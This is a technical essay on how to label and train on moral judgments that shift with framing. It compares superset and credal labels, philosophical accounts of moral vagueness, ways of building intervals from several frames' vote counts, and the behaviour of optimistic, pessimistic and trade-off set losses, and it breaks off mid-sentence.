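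Superset learning assumes that one of the candidates is the true label, so it commits to the epistemic reading. *Why Can Accurate Models Be Learned from Inaccurate Annotations?* (2025) divides the methods into those that average over the candidates and those that try to identify the true one, and treats both as ways of disambiguating. In Campagner's terms, superset learning allows the annotator to be vague but not mistaken.

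Credal learning usually makes a similar assumption about distributions. Wang and Chau allow the verdict on an item to vary, but the error bound they prove requires every credal label to contain the item's true distribution of verdicts. People's answers have such a distribution when the frame is fixed, but when people meet an item in several frames, there isn't one until somebody specifies the mix of frames. Wang and Chau also describe the members of a set as models that one may use for decisions without committing to any of them, which doesn't require the set to contain a true distribution.

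Ontic sets of verdicts don't need special learning methods. Kreiss and Augustin (2023), in *Consideration Set Sampling to Analyze Undecided Respondents*, treat each combination of parties as a category and apply standard classifiers. For a yes-or-no moral question, this adds a third class, "indeterminate". Three verdicts give seven classes, one for each non-empty set. The classifier then ignores the overlap between sets such as {wrong, optional} and {wrong, optional, required}, and some classes may have very few examples.

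### If frames distort a right verdict

On one account of Karl's case, there is a right answer, and the order of the stories makes some people miss it. The best label is then the right verdict, if anyone can establish it. Until someone does, an appropriate label is an epistemic set that bounds the probability that the act is wrong.

The interval from 0.32 to 0.68 is a poor choice here. The correct probability of "wrong" is 1 if the act is wrong and 0 if it isn't. Both values lie outside the interval, so the label excludes the truth. An "indeterminate" class would also misdescribe the item, because it would present people's mistakes as a feature of the act.

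The most useful evidence for this account would be that people who started from different frames reached the same verdict after reflection, kept it when asked again, and recognised their earlier answer as a mistake. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found instead that people who had reversed a verdict once were more likely to reverse again. Their participants weren't trying to reconcile several frames, though, so the study is only weak evidence against such convergence. Convergence wouldn't be conclusive evidence for the account either, because people might share a bias that reflection doesn't remove.

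A failure to converge wouldn't refute the account either. Dougherty's *Vagueness and Indeterminacy in Ethics* quotes Samuel Clarke, who in the early eighteenth century compared right and wrong to two entirely different colours that blend so gradually that even a skilled eye can't find the boundary. On this view, called *epistemicism*, borderline cases have right answers that we may be unable to discover. *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism* defends it against recent objections. An epistemicist would use an epistemic set for such a case and wouldn't expect it to shrink.

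### If there is no right verdict

In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams separates cases where people can't know what they ought to do from cases where what they ought to do is itself indeterminate. Vagueness is one possible source of indeterminacy. In *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness*, Schoenfield (2016) describes a father, Darryl, watching his two-year-old daughter in a park. He may look away for one second but not for five minutes, and it is hard to believe that one particular second makes the difference.

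*Supervaluation* is a theory of how to reason about such cases. It starts from the *precisifications* of a vague word, which are the ways of making it exact that respect its clear uses. On one precisification of "wrong", it might be wrong for Darryl to look away for more than 25 seconds, and on another, only for more than 35. A statement is true if it is true on every precisification, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. With these two precisifications, "It is wrong for Darryl to look away for 30 seconds" is neither true nor false, because it is true on the first and false on the second.

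| Statement | Limit of 25 seconds | Limit of 35 seconds | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking away is wrong | True | False | Neither |
| Looking away is not wrong | False | True | Neither |
| It is either wrong or not wrong | True | True | True |

The last row is a problem for superset learning. "Exactly one of the two verdicts is right" is true on each precisification, so it is true overall, although neither verdict is true overall. *Moral Vagueness as Semantic Vagueness* (Sud, 2019) describes the candidate meanings of "wrong" in the same way. The word refers to exactly one of them, but for each candidate, it is indeterminate whether the word refers to it. An item can therefore satisfy the literal assumption of superset learning even though neither verdict is true overall. A learner that then picks a verdict still makes a mistake, because the verdict it picks isn't true.

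On the ontic reading, the right label is {wrong, not wrong}, or in practice a class called "indeterminate". A credal label has to cover the whole interval from 0 to 1, because one precisification gives 0 and the other gives 1. An interval of 0.32 to 0.68 misdescribes the item, since no precisification makes the act 32% wrong. A probability of 0.50 also misdescribes it, because it doesn't distinguish the item from a fair bet on an unknown fact.

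It is less clear that Karl's case belongs here. *Moral Vagueness* describes borderline cases as ones in which the criteria for using a word seem to conflict. Perhaps seeing a disagreeable rescue first draws attention to the one person who dies, while seeing an agreeable one first draws attention to the people saved, so each order favours a different way of making "wrong" precise. But someone who thinks that only the number of deaths matters would call the other way a false moral theory, not an admissible precisification. Some moral theories leave no room for vagueness. Schoenfield's example is a form of utilitarianism that always requires producing the most pleasure, provided it is never vague which outcome contains the most.

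Philosophers also disagree about where moral indeterminacy comes from. On a simple semantic account, it arises because people have never settled exactly which acts "wrong" applies to. Dougherty raises the worry that, on this account, someone facing a hard moral choice could resolve it by asking a linguistic anthropologist how the community uses the word. That would be a strange way to settle a moral question, and the anthropologist's data would be similar to a dataset of people's verdicts. Schoenfield concludes that if moral facts are part of the basic structure of the world, any moral vagueness must be in the world too. Sud replies that the practical role of "wrong", such as its link to blame, can keep the word's meaning stable between communities and still leave several precise candidates for what it refers to. He accepts that this commits believers in moral facts to a great many precise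 moral properties.

An annotator doesn't have to settle that dispute, because both sides accept that some acts have no determinate verdict, and the label is the same either way. The word "ontic" can mislead, because Schoenfield uses "ontic vagueness" to mean vagueness in the world, but someone who thinks all vagueness is in language can still read a label ontically.

Evidence for indeterminacy would have to come from what people say once they understand the case. Dougherty discusses the argument that ideal judges would agree that a vague case is vague rather than keep disagreeing about it, as most of us would agree that it's vague whether a one-year-old cat is still a kitten. Testing this requires separate options for "I don't know" and an answer such as "there is no settled answer". If people who had seen every frame converged on "there is no settled answer", that would be good evidence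 that the item is indeterminate.

If Darryl's 30 seconds is a borderline case, verdicts on similar cases should become stable across frames as the time gets much shorter or longer. Epistemicists would expect the same pattern, so it can show that a case is borderline but not that it has no right answer.

### If the frames ask different questions

The third account is that the versions differ in a way that matters. The disease problem and the change from "you" to "Jim" may both be examples. Each version should then have its own label, which can be a single verdict or a point label. A set covering both answers would suggest doubt where there may be two definite answers. Pooling the answers is worse, because their average may not be a good answer to either question.

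The factual check described earlier can provide evidence for this account, and so can the way people respond when they see the versions together. If the questions differ, people should keep both answers and be able to explain why, whereas if the wording misled them, they should give one up. People are good at inventing reasons afterwards, so it is worth checking whether the difference they mention has the same effect in a new pair of stories. For Karl, this account looks the least likely of the three, since both groups read the same question about the same act and only the stories before it changed.

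### What instability can show

People also waver on questions that have definite answers. Two lines of equal length look unequal if one has arrowheads pointing outwards and the other has arrowheads pointing inwards. The drawing changes people's answers without making the lengths indeterminate, and a moral frame might work in the same way. Text that is hard to read can also contribute to disagreement. In one of Falk and Lapesa's collections, linguistic features of the tweets explained about 18% of the variation in disagreement, and text complexity accounted for more than half of that. Those annotators were identifying moral concerns rather than judging acts, but there is no reason to think that judgments of long or complicated dilemmas are unaffected.

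This objection rules out deducing indeterminacy from instability, but instability can still be evidence of it. The evidence is weaker the more often determinate items, those with a right answer, are also unstable. Suppose 20% of the items in a dataset are indeterminate and 80% of those get different judgments under different framings. If 40% of the determinate items are also unstable, finding that an item is unstable raises the probability that it is indeterminate from 20% to 33%. If only 5% are, the probability rises to 80%.

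Nobody knows how often people waver on hard moral questions that have a right answer, because measuring this would require a list of hard questions with agreed answers. Easy questions are a poor substitute, and the uncontroversial cases in the kidney study were probably too easy.

In the case of the lines, a ruler settles which is longer, and people who use one accept that they were wrong. No instrument settles moral questions this way, but the tests of reflection described above can provide some of the same evidence. An item is a better candidate for the "indeterminate" class if informed people keep wavering on it, or agree that it has no settled answer, than if a chi-square test merely shows that answers differ between frames. Stable answers are only weak evidence that an item is determinate, since people may give the same arbitrary answer to a borderline case in every frame.

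Without such evidence, it is safest to record the share of people who say "wrong" in each frame and define the label's probability as the chance that a random person gives that answer. That description is correct whichever account is true.

| Account of the item | Label that fits | Label that misdescribes it | Evidence for the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames distort a right verdict | The right verdict, or an epistemic set until someone finds it | An "indeterminate" class | People converge on one verdict after reflection |
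| There is no right verdict | An "indeterminate" class, or the whole set read ontically | A single verdict or a probability of 0.50 | Informed people agree that the case has no settled answer |
| Frames ask different questions | A separate label for each version | One set or one pooled probability | People who see both versions keep both answers and can explain why |

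## Building the label from judgments in several frames

If the probability means the chance that a random person says "wrong", there are several ways to turn judgments into a set. They give very different labels for item 1, an invented example that 35 out of 50 people called wrong in frame A, 20 in frame B and 27 in frame C.

### The range of the frames' shares

The simplest label runs from the lowest share to the highest. If a of the n judges in a frame say "wrong", the bounds are

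lower = smallest a/n in any frame, upper = largest a/n in any frame

This gives 0.40 to 0.70 for item 1 and 0.54 to 0.56 for the stable item 2. The label is right if the 50 judges in each frame match the wider population and if users meet some mix of these three frames and no others.

In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) build intervals the same way, but from several fine-tuned variants of one language model instead of several frames. They object to averaging because five variants that each prefer a different answer can have the same average as five that all hedge in the same way. Items 1 and 2 show the same problem, since both have a pooled probability of 0.547.

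### Allowing for small samples

Walley (1996) proposed the *imprecise Dirichlet model* for estimating proportions without prior information. A standard Bayesian estimate adds some imaginary judgments to the real ones, and somebody has to decide how many of them say "wrong". Walley's model fixes only their number, s, and considers every way of dividing them between the verdicts. The lower bound assumes that none of them say "wrong" and the upper bound assumes that they all do:

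lower = a/(n + s), upper = (a + s)/(n + s)

With s = 2, the interval is 0.673 to 0.712 for frame A, 0.385 to 0.423 for frame B and 0.519 to 0.558 for frame C. The smallest interval that contains all three is 0.385 to 0.712.

With n judges, each frame's interval has width s/(n + s), so it runs from 0 to 1 when there are no judges and narrows as judges are added. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, recommends setting s to 1 or 2. One of his reasons for using at least 1 comes from an example with 8 successes in 10 trials. Common tests of whether the true success rate is above one half give p-values from 0.011 to 0.055, depending on conventions unrelated to the data. With s = 1, the model gives the same two values as its lower and upper bounds on the probability that the rate is at most one half.

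Walley's bounds also don't depend on how finely the annotator divides the verdicts. A common Bayesian method does, because it adds one imaginary judgment per verdict. It puts the probability of "wrong" in frame B at 21/52, or 0.404. If the annotator splits "not wrong" into "optional" and "required", the estimate drops to 21/53, or 0.396, although nobody has changed their mind about whether the act is wrong.

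However, the model allows for only a small part of the sampling error. It moves item 1's bounds outwards by about 0.015 and 0.012, while the standard error of a share from 50 judges is nearly 0.07. Hutter (2009), in *Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, explains that the interval is a range of averages, one for each way of dividing the imaginary judgments. Allowing for the uncertainty around each average takes a further calculation, which gives 0.26 to 0.82 for item 1 and 0.39 to 0.70 for item 2, with s = 1 and 95% limits for each frame. An annotator who needs the label to contain the population's share in every frame should use these wider limits.

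With s = 2, the upper bound for a rare verdict can be too low. If none of 50 judges say "required", the upper bound for that verdict is 2/52, or 0.038. But if 5% of the population would say "required", about 8% of samples of 50 judges would include none of them. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) found the same problem in estimating how often several parts of a system fail together, and concludes that s = 2 pulls the estimates much too close to zero when a category has no cases.

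The model assumes that the judges are a random sample, or at least that their order carries no information, which is reasonable within a frame. Applying the model to all 150 judgments together gives an interval of 0.539 to 0.553, which excludes the shares in frames A and B. This interval describes only an equal mix of the three frames. Adding judges would narrow it around 0.547 but would not show that the frames differ.

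### Three or more verdicts

Suppose that the people who didn't call item 1 wrong had chosen between "optional" and "required" as follows.

| | Wrong | Optional | Required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame A | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Frame B | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| Frame C | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.30 |

The *convex hull* of these distributions is the smallest convex set that contains them all. Every member is a weighted average:

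q = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + w₃q₃

Here q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the three frames' distributions, and the weights w are non-negative and add up to 1. As in Karl's case, the weights represent the mix of frames users meet. The hull is a smaller triangle inside the triangle of all distributions, with one frame's distribution at each corner.

Separate bounds on each verdict (0.40 to 0.70, 0.16 to 0.44 and 0.10 to 0.30) again allow distributions that no mix of the frames can produce, and the region they define is about 1.8 times as large as the hull. The hull is therefore the better label if the annotator has the data for every frame. The hull and the larger region have the same bounds on each verdict, so bounds taken from real frames never conflict and never need the repair that *CreINNs* describes.

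To allow for small samples, one can replace each frame's distribution with the set that Walley's model gives. With s = 2, the model adds two imaginary judgments to each frame, and the set is a small triangle. Each corner of the triangle assigns both imaginary judgments to one verdict. Frame A's counts of 35, 10 and 5 give the corners (37, 10, 5), (35, 12, 5) and (35, 10, 7), each divided by 52. The label is then the convex hull of all nine corners from the three frames.

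### Verdicts that win in some frame

A superset label could list every verdict that gets the most votes in at least one frame. For item 1, "wrong" wins in frames A and C and "not wrong" wins in frame B, so the label is {wrong, not wrong}, which is uninformative because it includes every possible verdict. If the possible verdicts are instead "wrong", "optional" and "required", "optional" wins in frame B and "required" never wins, so the label is {wrong, optional}.

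This rule ignores the size of each majority, so it is very sensitive to chance. "Wrong" wins all three frames of item 2 by 27, 27 and 28 votes out of 50, so the label is {wrong}. But if the true share of "wrong" judgments is 0.547 in every frame, repeating the experiment with new judges would give "not wrong" a majority in at least one frame about half the time. The label would then change to {wrong, not wrong} even though framing had no effect.

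The rule can also omit a compromise verdict. Suppose that "wrong", "optional" and "required" get 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 in one frame, and 0.05, 0.45 and 0.50 in another. "Optional" ranks first in neither frame, but if users meet the two frames equally often, it ranks first overall, with an average of 0.45 against 0.275 for each of the others.

Manchingal and colleagues describe rules that avoid this omission. *E-admissibility* keeps every answer that is the most probable one under some distribution in the credal set, including the mixtures. *Interval dominance* needs only the bounds and drops an answer if its upper bound is below another answer's lower bound. Both rules keep all three verdicts in the compromise example. For item 1 with three verdicts, both give {wrong, optional}. Interval dominance drops "required" because its upper bound of 0.30 is below the lower bound of 0.40 for "wrong".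 It seems better to build the credal label first and derive any candidate list from it.

### Bounds that annotators state

A researcher can ask annotators for a probability range instead of counting verdicts, and people seem willing to give one. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2022), in *Precise or imprecise probabilities?*, asked older Americans about their chances of developing dementia and needing long-term care. Nearly half had no exact probability in mind and gave an interval. These questions are factual, so the result shows only that survey respondents can use the format.

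*Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022) collects similar judgments for images. Annotators can state their confidence in the two most likely labels and mark others as impossible. A rule then spreads the remaining probability over the other labels to produce one distribution. A credal label would leave that probability undivided. If someone says only that an act is "wrong" with a probability of 0.60, the label is the set of all distributions that give "wrong" 0.60 and split the other 0.40 between "optional" and "required".

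When asking annotators for a range, the researcher has to specify what it describes. An annotator who sees only frame A might estimate that 60% to 75% of people would say "wrong", and this range expresses the annotator's uncertainty about frame A alone. To get a range across frames, the researcher has to show the annotator all of them or describe how the wording may vary.

Annotators' ranges also need to be combined. Suppose three people give 0.50 to 0.65, 0.40 to 0.60 and 0.62 to 0.80. No value lies in all three ranges. The smallest interval that contains all three ranges is 0.40 to 0.80, but one careless annotator could widen it a great deal. Averaging the bounds gives 0.51 to 0.68. Careless answers affect this average less, but averaging treats real disagreement as error.

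*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) suggests how much stated ranges can depend on who states them. The language model GPT-5.1 read test questions about traits and values and gave the range of levels, on a scale from −3 to +3, at which the designated answer would be correct. The program that wrote the questions had already stored a range for each one. The two ranges matched exactly for only 17.8% of the questions about universalism and 12.8% of those about benevolence. Some of the mismatch may come from the format, since every stored range was one-sided. The ranges are of levels, not probabilities, so the comparison is only a reason not to rely on one annotator.

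### Credal sets with a coverage guarantee

*Conformal prediction* is a way of attaching a set to a model's prediction so that the set contains the truth with a chosen frequency. Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier (2024), in *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors*, use it to produce credal sets from items labelled with distributions. One version of their method works like this:

1. Train a model to predict the distribution of verdicts for an item.
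2. Take other items with known distributions, called calibration items, and measure the distance between each prediction and the known distribution.
3. For 90% coverage with 99 calibration items, find the 90th smallest distance.
4. For a new item, return every distribution within that distance of the prediction.

If the model predicts 0.55 for item 1 and the distance is 0.10, the set runs from 0.45 to 0.65. The set for item 2 would be just as wide, because this version uses the same distance for every item. The width therefore can't show which items are frame-unstable. Javanmardi and colleagues also try a model that predicts how uncertain each distribution is, which lets the size of the set vary between items.

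The guarantee requires *exchangeability*, which here means that the new item could equally well have been one of the calibration items. It also holds only on average over items. If a fifth of the items are frame-unstable, the sets can miss half of those and still reach 90% coverage overall.

Caprio, Stutz and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth*, give each verdict k a score E(k) based on the model's prediction. Their set contains every distribution λ with

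Σₖ λₖE(k) ≥ τ

where the calibration items determine the cut-off τ. They prove that this set is closed and convex, so it qualifies as a credal set. With only two verdicts, however, the formula sets at most one bound, and any set it returns reaches an end of the line. Suppose the scores are the predicted probabilities, 0.55 and 0.45, and τ is 0.49. The set is then 0.40 to 1, which includes a unanimous "wrong". This form is a poor choice for yes-or-no moral questions.

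When the known distributions come from a limited number of annotators, Caprio and colleagues note that the guarantee applies to the distribution that the aggregation method would produce. If the calibration labels pool the frames, the set for item 1 should contain 0.547 but is not guaranteed to contain 0.40 or 0.70. An annotator could change step 2 and record, for each calibration item, the largest distance between the prediction and any frame's distribution. The sets would then contain every frame's distribution for at least 90% of items, if new items have frames of the same kind. The sets would probably be wide, and a researcher would still need judgments in every frame for the calibration items. The method's main advantage is that it can then label new items that nobody has judged.

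### Relaxing a pooled probability

Wang and Chau describe a construction that needs only an ordinary point label. It keeps the probability α of the leading verdict as a lower bound and leaves the rest undivided:

label = every distribution that gives the leading verdict at least α

This is the natural way to record a statement such as "at least 70% likely to be a cat". Wang and Chau also apply it to the shares of annotators who chose each label. Its width is 1 − α, so the set is wider when the leading verdict is less popular.

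For the pooled judgments of item 1, the leading verdict is "wrong" and α is 0.547, so the label runs from 0.547 to 1. This range excludes the share who said "wrong" in frame B (40%) and, narrowly, the share in frame C (54%). It includes 1, which would mean that everyone said "wrong", although no frame came close to that. Item 2 gets the same label, so this construction gives no way to tell an unstable item from a stable one.

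The label is valid only if the true probability of the leading verdict is at least α. Wang and Chau acknowledge that this condition may fail when α comes from a limited number of annotations. It should fail often, because a sample's share is higher than the population's about half the time. Setting α to the lowest share in any frame would give item 1 an interval of 0.40 to 1, which includes the shares from all three frames but is twice as wide as their range.

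| Construction | Item 1 | Item 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled probability | 0.547 | 0.547 |
| Range of the frames' shares | 0.40 to 0.70 | 0.54 to 0.56 |
| Imprecise Dirichlet model, s = 2 | 0.385 to 0.712 | 0.519 to 0.577 |
| 95% limits in each frame, s = 1 | 0.26 to 0.82 | 0.39 to 0.70 |
| Verdicts that win in some frame | {wrong, not wrong} | {wrong} |
| Relaxed pooled probability | 0.547 to 1 | 0.547 to 1 |

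### Separating frames from judges

Judgments also vary because some groups of judges are stricter than others. *Structured Credal Learning* (Venkatesh, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2026) proposes a credal set that separates differences in the inputs from differences in how they are labelled. An *environment* is a distribution of inputs, such as the patients at one hospital. A *labeller* is a rule that gives a distribution of answers for each input, such as one doctor's way of reading scans. Each pair of an environment and a labeller defines a joint distribution of inputs and answers, and the *structured credal set* is the convex hull of all these joint distributions. The set describes a whole dataset rather than a single item.

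Three quantities limit its width. Let X be the largest distance between the inputs of two environments, M the largest average disagreement between two labellers in any one environment, and D their largest disagreement on any single input. Then

max(X, M) ≤ width ≤ X + min(M, (1 − X)D)

Disagreement between labellers matters only if the environment contains inputs on which they disagree. Venkatesh and colleagues call this the *gating effect* and show it in a simulation with two labellers who draw the line between two answers at different points. They shifted the inputs by the same distance each time (about 0.38), but the combined distance rose sharply wherever the inputs fell between the two lines. Similarly, two groups of judges who disagree only about killing one person to save several would look identical on a dataset about broken promises.

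Frames work poorly as environments if the input is the full text, even though they are the situations in which people meet an item. Two frames then never share an input, so X is 1 and the width must also be 1, even for a dataset in which framing changes nobody's verdict.

If the input is the item without its wording, every frame has the same inputs and X is 0. The frames then differ only in how people answer, so each frame counts as a labeller. With a single environment, the width equals the largest average disagreement between two labellers. In a dataset split equally between items 1 and 2, frames A and B differ by 0.30 on item 1 and by 0 on item 2, so the width is 0.15.

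Frames can help define environments if each environment is a mix of frames. Suppose 80% of one website's readers see frame A of item 1 and 20% see frame B, while another website has the opposite proportions. The two input distributions overlap, and the distance between them is 0.60. About 64% of readers would call the act wrong on the first website and 46% on the second, even if the two sites' readers are equally strict. Groups of judges can then act as the labellers, and the structured set separates the effect of wording from the effect of who is judging.

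A label can separate the effect of the frame from differences between judges only if the data allow it. Each of item 1's judges saw a randomly chosen frame, so only chance could make one frame's judges stricter than another's. If one country had judged frame A and another country frame B, no way of building the label could separate the effect of the country from the effect of the frame. To compare groups of judges as well, a researcher needs judgments from every group in every frame.

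### Why more frames make a wider label

A serious weakness of all the labels based on extremes is that their width depends on which frames the researcher tries and how many. Adding a frame can widen the range but never narrow it. Manchingal and colleagues warn that sets built from minimums and maximums are comparable only if they have the same number of members.

Some of the growth is due to chance. The earlier figure of 0.12 was the average range for a stable item in three frames. The table gives the average range for more frames and more judges.

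| Number of frames | 50 judges per frame | 500 judges per frame |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

Spreading a fixed number of judges over more frames makes the problem worse. With 150 judges in total, the average chance width rises from 0.12 with three frames to 0.40 with ten.

More judges would remove the chance component, but the range would still depend on the frames. If the true shares vary between possible frames with a standard deviation of 0.10, the range will average about 0.17 for three frames, 0.31 for ten and 0.50 for a hundred. The width of item 1 is therefore undefined until somebody specifies the frames, and anyone who wants a wide label can get one by searching for an extreme wording.

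Researchers who test language models have the same difficulty with prompts. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023) measures a model's "spread", which is its highest accuracy minus its lowest across prompt formats. The study found no feature that reliably predicted the spread. If framing effects are as unpredictable, a researcher can't estimate the width of an item's interval from features such as the item's length, so they have to collect judgments in several frames.

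### Four remedies

**A fixed list of frames.** Using the same frames and the same number of judges for every item makes widths comparable, such as item 1's 0.30 and item 2's 0.02. The report should name the list beside each label, because the label applies only to those frames. A list that suits every item may be hard to find. Changes in order or viewpoint suit many items, but a description in terms of lives saved or lost makes no sense for a story about a broken promise.

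**Shrinkage.** This method moves each frame's share towards the pooled share, by an amount that depends on how much of the variation chance could explain. A simple version multiplies each frame's distance from the pooled share by

1 − (F − 1)/χ²

where F is the number of frames and χ² is the statistic from the test for framing effects. If the result is negative, the multiplier is zero. Item 1 has a χ² of 9.1, so the multiplier is 1 − 2/9.1, or 0.78, and the interval shrinks from 0.40–0.70 to 0.43–0.67. Item 2 has a χ² of only 0.05, so its interval collapses to the pooled 0.547.

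With three frames and 50 judges per frame, shrinkage would reduce the average chance width of a stable item from 0.12 to about 0.03, although the item would still get some width about 37% of the time. The disadvantage is that the label may exclude a frame's true share. Shrinkage therefore suits an annotator who wants the width to measure the framing effect, while the wider 95% limits suit one who wants the label to contain every frame's true share.

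Three frames are too few to estimate an item's variation well, so information from other items helps. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, use this approach for the accuracy of language models. They estimate the probability of a correct answer from one number for the prompt template and another for the question. They could estimate how accuracy varied over 100 templates on a large set of exam questions with only as many model queries as it takes to run two templates in full.

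The simplest form of their model would fail for moral labels, because it assumes that a template makes every question easier or harder to the same degree. Items 1 and 2 have the same total number of "wrong" verdicts, so the model would estimate 0.62, 0.47 and 0.55 for both in frames A, B and C. This would understate the framing effect on item 1 and estimate one for item 2, which has none. A version for moral items needs to let a frame's effect vary by item.

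The label can use the 5th and 95th percentiles of the shares instead of the lowest and highest, as Maia Polo and colleagues do for accuracy. As more frames are added, these percentiles stabilize, while the extremes keep moving apart. Percentiles don't help with a short list of frames, because by the usual definition the 5th percentile is the lowest value until there are more than 20 frames.

Quantiles don't remove sampling error either. With 50 judges per frame, the interval for a stable item settles at a width of about 0.23, not zero. Quantiles also ignore the most extreme frames by design, which is a mistake if one common wording reverses most people's verdicts. They work best when combined with shrinkage and used for language-model judges, which can answer hundreds of frames many times each.

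The annotator can store the counts for each frame (35 of 50, 20 of 50 and 27 of 50) and the text of each frame alongside the label. This takes almost no extra effort, and a later user can then calculate any of the labels in the table above, apply shrinkage or replace the equal mix of frames with a more realistic one. Someone who adds a fourth frame can also compare the new interval with the one from the original three.

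A sensible default is to store the counts from a fixed list of frames and calculate the interval when training begins. The counts don't determine which set to train on, but keeping them makes it possible to change that choice later. The interval can be calculated with shrinkage if its width has to be meaningful, or with 95% limits if coverage matters more.

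## Training on sets: the loss functions and what each one teaches

The judgments in three frames give item 1 the interval 0.40 to 0.70, but each step of ordinary training needs a single target. A set loss provides that target with a rule that selects or averages members of the set based on the model's current prediction. Different rules lead a model trained on this same label to predict 0.50, 0.55 or 0.70.

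### Optimistic, pessimistic and trade-off losses

Let Q be the label, p the prediction and L(q, p) an ordinary loss, such as cross-entropy or KL divergence, against one member q. Then

optimistic loss = the smallest L(q, p) for any q in Q

pessimistic loss = the largest L(q, p) for any q in Q

trade-off loss = ½ (optimistic loss + pessimistic loss)

Each training step with a set loss is an ordinary step towards a single distribution. In a standard classifier, a final function turns the network's raw scores into probabilities p, and the gradient of cross-entropy or KL divergence with respect to those scores is p − q, where q is the target distribution. With a set loss, q is the member of the set that the rule has just selected, and the rule selects again after each step.

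### Item 1 by itself

A network's prediction for one item also depends on what it learns from others. It helps to ignore that at first and ask where each loss is smallest for item 1 alone. Here p is the predicted probability of "wrong", and q can be anything from 0.40 to 0.70. Cross-entropy for two verdicts can be written as

H(q, p) = −log(1 − p) + q log((1 − p)/p)

This loss is a straight line in q, so its smallest and largest values are at the ends of the interval. If p is below 0.50, the line slopes upwards, so the loss is smallest at q = 0.40 and largest at q = 0.70. If p is above 0.50, the two swap. If p is 0.50, the loss is 0.693 for every q.

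Optimistic cross-entropy is therefore H(0.40, p) below 0.50 and H(0.70, p) above it. It has two local minima, one at p = 0.40, where the loss is 0.673, and one at p = 0.70, where the loss is 0.611. The minimum at 0.70 is lower because that end of the interval has lower entropy. But the loss peaks at 0.50 between them, so a model that starts below 0.50 will settle at 0.40.

Pessimistic cross-entropy uses the opposite ends. If the interval includes 0.50, the loss falls until p reaches 0.50 and rises afterwards, so training moves p towards 0.50 whether the interval runs from 0.49 to 0.51 or from 0.05 to 0.95.

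Trade-off cross-entropy averages the losses at the two ends. Because H is linear in q, the average is exactly the loss against the midpoint:

½ H(0.40, p) + ½ H(0.70, p) = H(0.55, p)

This holds for every p, not just at the minimum. Training this way on yes-or-no items therefore gives the same model as training on the midpoints as point labels, so the set adds nothing. For item 1, the midpoint is also within 0.004 of the pooled probability.

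KL divergence is cross-entropy minus the entropy of q, so its optimistic version is zero for any prediction from 0.40 to 0.70. Such a prediction is a member of the set, and its divergence from itself is zero. For a prediction outside the interval, the target is the nearer end.

The pessimistic version takes the larger of D(0.40 ‖ p) and D(0.70 ‖ p), and it is smallest where the two are equal. Writing h(q) for the entropy of q, this means

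0.30 log((1 − p)/p) = h(0.70) − h(0.40) = 0.611 − 0.673

which gives p = 0.552. The trade-off version also leads to 0.552, since its optimistic half is zero there.

```
CROSS-ENTROPY   O optimistic   T trade-off   P pessimistic   * all three

prediction   loss
             0.60      0.70      0.80      0.90      1.00      1.10
  0.25                    O               T                P
  0.30                 O           T            P
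  0.35               O        T        P
  0.40              O     T     P
  0.45               O  T  P
  0.50                *
  0.55             O  T  P
  0.60          O     T     P
  0.65         O        T        P
  0.70        O            T            P
  0.75         O               T                P
  0.80           O                    T                   P

KL DIVERGENCE

prediction   loss
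             0.00      0.10      0.20      0.30      0.40
  0.25            O                   T                   P
  0.30         O               T               P
  0.35        O           T           P
  0.40       O        T        P
  0.45       O     T      P
  0.50       O   T   P
  0.55       O T  P
  0.60       O   T   P
  0.65       O     T      P
  0.70       O         T        P
  0.75        O            T            P
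  0.80          O                 T                P
```

The next table gives the target that each loss selects at two different predictions, and where training ends.

| Loss | Target at p = 0.45 | Target at p = 0.60 | Final prediction | Loss there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic KL | 0.45 | 0.60 | Anything from 0.40 to 0.70 | 0 |
| Optimistic cross-entropy | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.70, or 0.40 from a start below 0.50 | 0.611 or 0.673 |
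| Pessimistic KL | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.552 | 0.046 |
| Pessimistic cross-entropy | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| Trade-off KL | 0.575 | 0.50 | 0.552 | 0.023 |
| Trade-off cross-entropy | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.688 |

Convexity explains why only one of the curves has two minima. KL divergence is jointly convex in the target and the prediction, so minimising it over the target leaves a function that is convex in the prediction. Cross-entropy is convex in the prediction but not in both jointly, so the optimistic version need not be convex and can have two minima.

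The two pessimistic losses measure different things when the mix of frames isn't known in advance. Cross-entropy measures the total loss, which is 0.693 for a prediction of 0.50 whatever the mix. KL divergence measures only the excess over the lowest loss achievable if the mix were known. A prediction of 0.552 limits that excess to 0.046, while a prediction of 0.50 could incur 0.082.

The same patterns hold for three verdicts. Optimistic cross-entropy always leads to the member with the lowest entropy, since minimising over q and p in either order gives the same answer. Pessimistic cross-entropy leads to the member with the highest entropy. For item 1's distributions over wrong, optional and required, the optimistic loss leads to (0.70, 0.20, 0.10), which is frame A's distribution, so the judgments in frames B and C have no effect on the final prediction. The pessimistic loss leads to (0.46,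 0.32, 0.22).

The trade-off loss no longer reduces to a fixed point label, because the corners with the smallest and largest losses change as the prediction changes. Minimizing it still gives a single distribution, (0.566, 0.288, 0.146). "Required" gets 0.146, less than the 0.187 it has in an equal mix of the three frames, though there is no reason in the judgments for the lower value.

### When the label is a list

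Superset labels need a rule too, and partial-label learning has two main ones. Lv, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Average Losses for Partial-Label Learning*, trace both. Identification started with Jin and Ghahramani's method, which repeatedly re-estimates which candidate is the true one. Averaging started with Hüllermeier and Beringer, who let the candidate labels of similar examples vote on a new one. As a loss, averaging gives every candidate equal weight:

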